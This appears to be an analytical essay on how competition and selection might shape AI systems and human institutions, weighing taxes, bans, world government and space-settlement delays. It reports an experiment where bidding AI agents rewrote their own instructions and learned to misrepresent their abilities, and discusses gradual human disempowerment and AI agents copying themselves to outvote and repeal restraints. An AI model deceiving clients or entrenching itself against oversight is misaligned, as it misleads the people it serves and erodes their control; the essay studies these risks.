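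Markets may reward deception when buyers cannot check what they are getting. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an experiment by Zonghao Ying and others in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions. The agents learned to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts.

Changing the form of competition can greatly change how agents behave. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), attacks made up 9 to 14 per cent of agents' actions when they had to compete to survive, but stopped completely when all of them survived and competed for mates instead. Selfish agents also do not always win. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) describes selfish agents that saw others of their own type as their most dangerous rivals and attacked them first, which left each to face groups of cooperating agents alone. Both results are weak evidence about how traits evolve over generations,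 because the agents' behaviour came mainly from what their language models had already learned.

Boudry argues that having many people choose among AI systems makes it less likely that one dangerous type will prevail, just as different breeders produced very different dogs. His argument depends on people wanting different things. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models 512 users who choose AI assistants, and the attitudes to give them, by imitating what performs well. The simulated population keeps returning to a similar mix of types rather than settling on one. Many independent users can therefore still push AI in a common direction if they all copy what performs well.

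### When competitors change the rules

A tax works only while the people and companies it restrains cannot repeal it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system tried to seize power. Governments serve their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI took over these roles, elections might continue, but governments would lose less by ignoring voters. Companies that profited from replacing people would also have more money to influence laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

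This kind of influence can create a tipping point. Suppose the same two types have growth rates 2 points apart, and the government would set the tax at 2.5 points if the competitors had no influence, but the rate falls in proportion to their share of wealth. When they own 20 per cent, the tax is exactly 2 points. If their share is smaller, the tax shrinks it further and their influence declines. If it is larger, their share grows, which lowers the tax and speeds up their growth. The tax that rises with the competitors' share avoids this problem, but only if they cannot rewrite it.

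Subsidies can also weaken the people they are meant to protect. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits to rentier states, which get their money from sources such as oil and depend less on their citizens. Such a government gains power over people who live on its payments instead of wages. In the example where eudaemonic agents own a tenth of all wealth, more than a third of their growth comes from the subsidy. *Position* concludes that governments should pass a token tax before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. But a later government could still repeal the tax, even if it was passed early.

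Ownership rules could let people receive AI's earnings directly. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal entity for AI agents called an A-corp, which would hold assets and have a human owner. The owner would have little reason to let the AI spend those assets on its own goals. The paper responds to the objection that A-corps would speed up human disempowerment by arguing that the income from automation will go somewhere regardless, and that some kinds of disempowerment need political remedies. The owner would be a weak safeguard, though, if they approved whatever the AI recommended.

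The state may also struggle to tell which way of life it is protecting. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against independent AI agents. These teams could win because they are more efficient, even if their work reflects human values less well. A tax that exempted every business with human staff would exempt these teams too.

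*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. A long pause would give people more time to respond. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that noticing the problem would be enough, because the institutions people would use to respond face the same pressures. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop the process. Among other things, they propose tracking AI's share of economic output and of major corporate decisions, which might reveal an approaching tipping point.

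### A theory of lineages that choose their own numbers

*The Theory of Strategic Evolution* (Vallier, 2025) models competition among "strategic replicators", which are lineages that have goals, control resources and decide how many copies of themselves to run. Lineages with better results receive more resources. Vallier concludes that giving AI systems good personalities will fail under selection, and that stability requires limits on how far they can change their goals or the rules of selection. One theorem shows that suitable prices can bring about any efficient allocation of resources. This supports Bostrom's preference for taxes over bans, though a government would still have to find the right prices and keep them in force.

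Another theorem, with a computer-checked proof, gives a condition for systems with several levels, such as an economy and a government, to be stable. In a simple case with two levels, a disturbance must shrink each time it passes from one to the other and back. Suppose each unit of economic power gained by AI shifts policy by 0.5 units, and each unit of policy change adds 0.8 units of economic power. The original unit returns as 0.4, and the disturbance dies out. If the first effect is 1.5 units, the original unit returns as 1.2, then 1.44, and keeps growing. The mutual reinforcement that Kulveit and colleagues fear would require effects of this strength, which nobody has measured.

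Vallier's framework assumes that lineages compete for limited resources, choose their copies according to their goals, and gain fitness from performance. It also assumes that selection favours better performers and that innovation is rare. Competition for limited resources is plausible, since two systems cannot use the same chip at the same time. The link between performance and fitness is less certain, because a company may withdraw a profitable system that fails a safety test. Counting safety as part of performance would preserve the assumption, but then we could not use the model to predict which traits will win without also predicting what people will demand.

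The assumption that innovation is rare is doubtful if AI systems help design their successors, because a new competitor may arrive before selection among the old ones has finished. Vallier extends the model to continuing but bounded innovation. Part of the theory also assumes additivity, which roughly means that different agents' contributions can be added together. Bostrom's mental modules would violate this assumption if each became more productive when combined with the others.

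Vallier also proves that no voting system can satisfy standard fairness conditions and remain immune to voters who create more voters. In an electorate of 1,000, a single agent that made 1,000 copies of itself would have a majority. A society that gave such agents the vote would have to limit copying or deny votes to new copies. Otherwise, the agents could vote to repeal the taxes that restrained them.

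## When is blocking worth its risks?

A tax or ban that restrains the most competitive strategy needs a strong enforcer, and the enforcer may turn out to be worse than the strategy. Whether to take that risk depends partly on what would happen if nobody restrained the strategy. Assadi discusses the danger of leaving it unrestrained as "value erosion", Allan Dafoe's term for a future that competition leaves far worse than it could have been. Evolution produced much of what is good in today's world, and a future shaped by it is not bad by definition. But Assadi sees no reason to expect a perfect match between what is good and what spreads well. If the best possible futures are many times better than merely good ones, an imperfect match could lose most of that potential.

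### What might a competitive world keep?

Carlsmith compares consciousness to holidays in a demanding job. An employer who cares only about output gives staff only as much holiday as keeps them productive, and if unconscious workers could do the job more cheaply, competition would favour them. Leisure and care for the weak could disappear in the same way. Even a small advantage would be enough, because it adds up over many generations. The result could be worse than an empty world if the most efficient way of working involved suffering.

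Carlsmith thinks this picture may be too bleak, even for a world of agents that value growth for its own sake. Such agents would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would probably be highly intelligent and keep learning. Consciousness may come with any mind that can model itself and the world, though nobody knows whether it does. If it does, competition could not remove it without making the mind less capable. He is more doubtful about pleasure, though it might accompany getting what one wants. He is also more doubtful about beauty. He doesn't find missiles beautiful, although some people think that beauty, as in a gazelle, is just good function.

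Under unrestrained competition, cooperation would probably survive among agents that could help or harm one another, but it would not protect the weak. The resulting world might also be varied and constantly changing, like an ecosystem. Carlsmith suggests that people might see it as they see nature today, which some admire and others consider full of suffering. He still opposes simply allowing such competition, because he finds it plausible enough that the outcome would be very bad.

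A member of Carlsmith's audience objected that markets reward firms for giving people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets respond to demand in proportion to the buyers' wealth. If the wealthy agents were unconscious machines that wanted staples and paperclips, markets would supply them very efficiently.

### When does competition produce values like ours?

Beren Millidge made a more optimistic case in a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025. He began with plankton, which compete intensely in a fairly uniform ocean without any one species taking over. An organism can't spend the same energy on two abilities, and the more common a species becomes, the more others gain by countering it. But plankton presumably have no values, so their diversity shows only that competition need not produce uniformity.

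Human values are better evidence. Millidge argues that affection, play and anger at cheats evolved under harsh competition because they helped animals learn and cooperate. Human societies later developed these drives into ideals such as justice and duty. He doubts that such values depend on spare resources, because traits tend to drift at random when selection relaxes, and most random changes are not improvements.

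He lists conditions for this to happen again among AI systems. Power must be roughly equal, or at least no agent can be stronger than all the others combined. An agent with 30 per cent of all power can dominate any single rival with 10 per cent, but seven such rivals can defeat it if they unite. Agents must also gain from trade, communicate well, and remember how others behaved. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs from the tit-for-tat example, an agent gains by betraying a partner who never forgives only if the chance of another round is below one half.

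Millidge's last condition is that agents cannot calculate everything. People follow rules such as "do not steal" partly because they can't work out the consequences of every theft. An AI with enough computing power might cooperate only until betrayal became profitable. AI systems might also break other conditions by merging instead of trading, or by reading one another's minds so well that cheating became impossible. Cooperation would then be easy, but the values that people developed to deal with cheats would have no purpose.

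Readers of the talk objected that cooperating with others is different from valuing them. One compared useful habits to his appointment calendar, which he replaced as soon as someone suggested a better one. Most people don't hope to preserve a friendship that either side would drop so easily. Another reader said that corporations have reputations and keep agreements, but a world containing only corporations would be dead. A third said that humans cooperate with people of similar power and treat other animals much worse.

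Millidge conceded that competition does not always produce goodness, and that cooperation among AI systems need not include humans. His evidence comes mainly from one family of animals. It is also subject to a selection effect, because only creatures with values could notice that competition had produced those values. His argument still gives a reason to keep power dispersed, because even his optimistic account requires rough equality.

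### Hanson's preference for competition

Robin Hanson is more willing to let competition continue. In *Will Design Escape Selection?* he observes that people explain most of history by competition but imagine good futures as the result of planning. He attributes this to rising wealth, which he thinks has revived the attitudes of foragers, who made decisions by consensus and avoided open competition. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of uploads under intense competition. In the discussion under *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a commenter who appears to be Hanson says the book's world probably contains more of what he values than ours does.

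Hanson also has an argument for people who don't share that taste. In *Neo Social Darwinism*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that anyone who wants something to exist long after their death must promote things that last, and that natural selection is our main account of what lasts. He says this does not obviously recommend war or genocide, which invite retaliation, but he cannot guarantee that it never will. In a poll of his social media followers, only 10 per cent favoured policies that resist Darwinian outcomes, but his followers are not a typical sample.

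Hanson's argument shows that plans for the distant future have to survive selection. A lasting institution that restrains competition would meet that requirement, so the argument does not show that people should leave what the future contains to selection. His case against such institutions depends on his separate claim that they decay.

### Tyranny without an outside world

A block might also work perfectly and still be a moral failure. Bryan Caplan discusses this danger in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Totalitarian governments try to control nearly every part of life, and the estimates he cites attribute 65 million deaths to Maoist China alone. Caplan argues that failed policies do not explain why such governments end. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform came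 later, in better times, from new leaders who were unwilling to continue.

A totalitarian government can protect its future leaders from foreign ideas by cutting off contact with other countries, as North Korea has done. But it then learns little from those countries and falls behind them, until they can overthrow it at little risk. A totalitarian world state would have no neighbours to envy or fear, so it could stagnate safely. Stagnation might even help, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than avoiding only dangerous changes. A world of several totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's novel *1984*, could be stable for similar reasons. So having many governments is not enough protection if they all govern the same way.

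Caplan thinks better surveillance of the public would make little difference, since these governments already controlled their citizens. The governments were more vulnerable to secret sceptics within the ruling party, whom brain scans or genetic tests might one day identify.

Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and last at least another 1,000. His estimate is 0.1 per cent if the number of countries does not fall, and 25 per cent if it falls to one. Bostrom suggested to him that a democratic world government might offer better protection than the present system. Caplan answered that any world government would probably begin as a democracy, and that the danger is what it could become once no free country remained outside it. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people harmed by a world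 government's policies could not escape by moving abroad.

These figures allow a rough comparison with the risks of competition. Someone who gives a 70 per cent chance to a lack of strong coordination and the same to a lack of defensive advantage should give at least a 49 per cent chance to an evolutionary future without a world government. Suppose that a world government would certainly prevent that future but would add about 25 percentage points to the risk of lasting tyranny, by Caplan's figures. If the two outcomes are equally bad, world government looks worthwhile. If the evolutionary future is only half as bad as tyranny, or the government restrains competition only half the time, world government no longer has an advantage. All the inputs are guesses, and a tyranny that lasts 1,000 years may still end. But the calculation explains why people who agree about the danger of competition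 can disagree about world government.

Assadi warns that efforts to stop value erosion may also be futile, because even the best achievable effort may do little to reduce the risk. People who expect value erosion because leaders have little influence over history should doubt their own influence too. This objection is strongest against attempts to redirect a whole civilisation, and weaker when a few actors control an important step, as they do with rocket launches. Assadi thinks promoting agreements between states may be more promising than promoting a world government.

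### Stagnation and shared mistakes

A world government could do harm without becoming a tyranny. *Will World Government Rot?* grants that it could prevent wars between states and deal with global problems such as climate change, but it would also be a single point of failure. Hanson later decided he had overlooked the possibility that a competent world government would be worse than an incompetent one. The Overcoming Bias post *Beware Competent World Govt* considers futarchy, his proposal that people vote on goals and use betting markets to choose the policies most likely to achieve them. A world futarchy told to preserve itself and please its residents might suppress every rival while its population lived comfortably but shrank towards extinction.

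Mistakes do more damage when every society makes them at once. Caplan cites an estimate that about 30 million people starved in China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958. By 1961 China was buying wheat from Canada and Australia, which had not adopted the same policies. If one government had imposed those policies on the whole world, no country would have had a surplus to sell, and reformers would have had no better-fed country to point to.

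Fear makes such mistakes harder to correct. Caplan notes that people in totalitarian states avoid reporting bad news because it sounds like disloyalty, and that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. These governments can achieve some goals quickly, as Stalin did with nuclear weapons, but only after their leaders recognise the problem.

The world can also become uniform without a world government. Hanson points out that officials in different countries already follow similar policies on medicine, aviation and nuclear power, partly because they belong to the same international community and are reluctant to deviate from its consensus.

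### What can delay achieve?

If every block eventually fails, a block's value depends on what people do before it fails. The most ambitious proposal for that time is the "long reflection". MichaelA (2020), in *Quotes about the long reflection*, cites a Global Priorities Institute description of it as a period of perhaps tens of thousands of years in which humanity would work out what is ultimately valuable before making any irreversible decision, such as settling space. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, lists proposed lengths from centuries to millions of years.

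The dangers of waiting matter much more than the lost time. If the usable future lasts a billion years, waiting 10,000 years wastes only one part in 100,000 of it. But suppose that acting immediately carries a 20 per cent chance of a disastrous choice, and that each century of study halves this risk. The first century removes 10 percentage points of risk, the fourth removes 1.25, and the fifth only about 0.6. If each century also brings a 1 per cent chance of extinction or of a pause that never ends, humanity should stop after four, because the fifth would add more risk than it removes. Even if waiting were 100 times safer, humanity should stop after about a thousand years. Waiting much longer makes sense only if moral learning is very slow or waiting is almost perfectly safe.

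Hanson doubts that a long reflection would be safe. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* reports his argument that many small choices add up within decades to changes that are too difficult to reverse in practice. Preventing all of them for centuries would require a far more intrusive government than preventing nuclear war. People would grow used to a static world, and if ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever. One reader replies that a reflection could permit changes that are difficult but possible to reverse. Another points out that if people ignore the difficulty of reversal, hardly anything short of extinction is irreversible.

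Hanson accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time. One reader expects this to work best for technologies that are expensive and offer individuals no clear benefit. Few people would accept a ban on a cure for ageing while philosophers discussed whether an ageless society was desirable.

Authorities should use a limited delay to prepare something specific, such as a defence against the strategy or a tax that could replace the ban. Whatever replaces the ban must also work quickly, because a strategy that gains 50 per cent on its rivals each generation grows from one in a million to 1 per cent of the population in about 23 generations. If the strategy is software that copies itself daily, the authorities have just over three weeks to detect it and respond before it reaches that share.

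### Who can correct a permanent rule?

If a block could last forever, its designers would have enormous influence over everyone born later. Millidge mentions two ways to choose rules for minds with different values. One is John Rawls's veil of ignorance, under which people choose rules without knowing what position they will occupy. The other is to combine everyone's goals, weighted by how much power each person has. Powerful groups would accept the second method more readily, but it would give little weight to the poor and none to people not yet born, unless someone powerful cared about them.

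Founders can also be badly wrong. In 1787, in a passage Assadi quotes, John Adams predicted that American institutions would "not wholly wear out for thousands of years". He added that if they started out wrong, only accident could return them to the right path. The US Constitution, drafted that year, stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and protected this clause from amendment until then. Congress banned the imports as soon as the clause expired. The Constitution set no expiry date for slavery itself, which ended only after a civil war.

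A procedure for correcting bad rules will sometimes remove good ones. Suppose a council reviews a rule once a century, with a 1 per cent chance of repealing it if it is good and a 20 per cent chance if it is bad. Over 10,000 years, a bad rule will almost certainly be repealed, but a good one has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving. Now suppose the council groups its reviews into pairs and repeals the rule only if both reviews in a pair favour repeal. A good rule then has a 99.5 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 years, and a bad one has a 13 per cent chance. These figures assume that the reviews are independent. If people who grow up under a rule come to regard it as natural, as Hanson fears, a bad rule could survive far longer.

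*How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)* proposes that major new institutions should expire unless people reauthorise them. Its model is Intelsat, an American-led project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat began under interim agreements, and negotiations for permanent ones started five years later. The temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join.

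Automatic expiry is safer when an unnecessary ban would do more lasting harm than a lapse. When a single lapse would be irreversible, a ban should continue until someone repeals it. Even then, no small group should be able to veto the repeal.

### Four ways to limit competition

A government could ban one dangerous strategy, or several governments could adopt a world constitution with only a few rules. Governments could also postpone settling space or protect differences between societies. These options require very different powers.

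| Option | What enforcers must detect | Whom it must bind | How people could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow ban | Forbidden acts, or hidden goals if the ban covers values | Everyone able to use the strategy | Repeal is simple, but a lapse may be irreversible |
| Minimal world constitution | Violations by governments and by its own officials | Every state and later settlement | Only by amendment or rebellion, since no outside power exists |
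| Postponed settlement | Launches and preparations for them | Everyone able to launch | One decision can end it, but nobody can recall the fastest probes |
| Protected diversity | Conquest, pressure to conform and closed borders | The strongest societies above all | Each society can change its own rules, but lost cultures are hard to restore |

A narrow ban on acts interferes least with everything else. Banning a value system is much more dangerous. People who adopt their rivals' methods and postpone their own goals may behave exactly like agents that value only growth, so the authorities would have to examine minds to tell them apart. A government that could do this could also find the secret sceptics who, in Caplan's account, have been the main threat to totalitarian rule. A ban on copying without a licence would avoid the need to examine minds, though it would also restrict some harmless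 agents.

A minimal constitution could cover strategies nobody had foreseen, but it might not stay minimal. Caplan notes that the European Economic Community grew into the European Union, and predicts that a world environmental agency strong enough to achieve its goals would end up running much of its members' domestic policy. A reader of Hanson's post on rot suggests limiting a central body to planet-wide threats and human rights, and leaving nearly everything else to smaller units. Someone would still have to stop the central body from classifying more and more problems as planet-wide threats.

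Postponing space settlement is attractive because few organisations can launch large spacecraft and others can see the launches. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests delaying widespread settlement and restricting attempts to claim resources beyond Earth. It also explains that such restraint would become difficult, because the solar system offers about a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth, and whoever took it first could outgrow every other country without fighting. Waiting would also keep everyone in one place, where a single catastrophe could kill them all. If Hanson is right that a world government would want to forbid settlement anyway, a postponement it ran might never end.

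Protected diversity leaves the most room for correcting mistakes. MacAskill wants to keep as many options open as possible, in what Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* calls a "morally exploratory world". Caplan argues that competition encourages governments to treat people well, because people and capital can leave, and that it lets everyone compare policies. Countries can trade freely without merging politically. But diversity does not block a superior strategy, since any society that permits the strategy may outgrow the others.

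Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require substantial limits on competition, at least where agents value growth for its own sake. He also warns that people who call for more control tend to imagine the version they would like, and may get a worse one. A questioner said his conclusion resembled how liberal democracies already regulate capitalism, and Carlsmith largely agreed. Democracies can usually repeal such regulations, and other countries can try different ones. A worldwide ban would remove the safeguard of other countries trying something different, which is a strong reason to keep the ban narrow and let societies differ in everything else.
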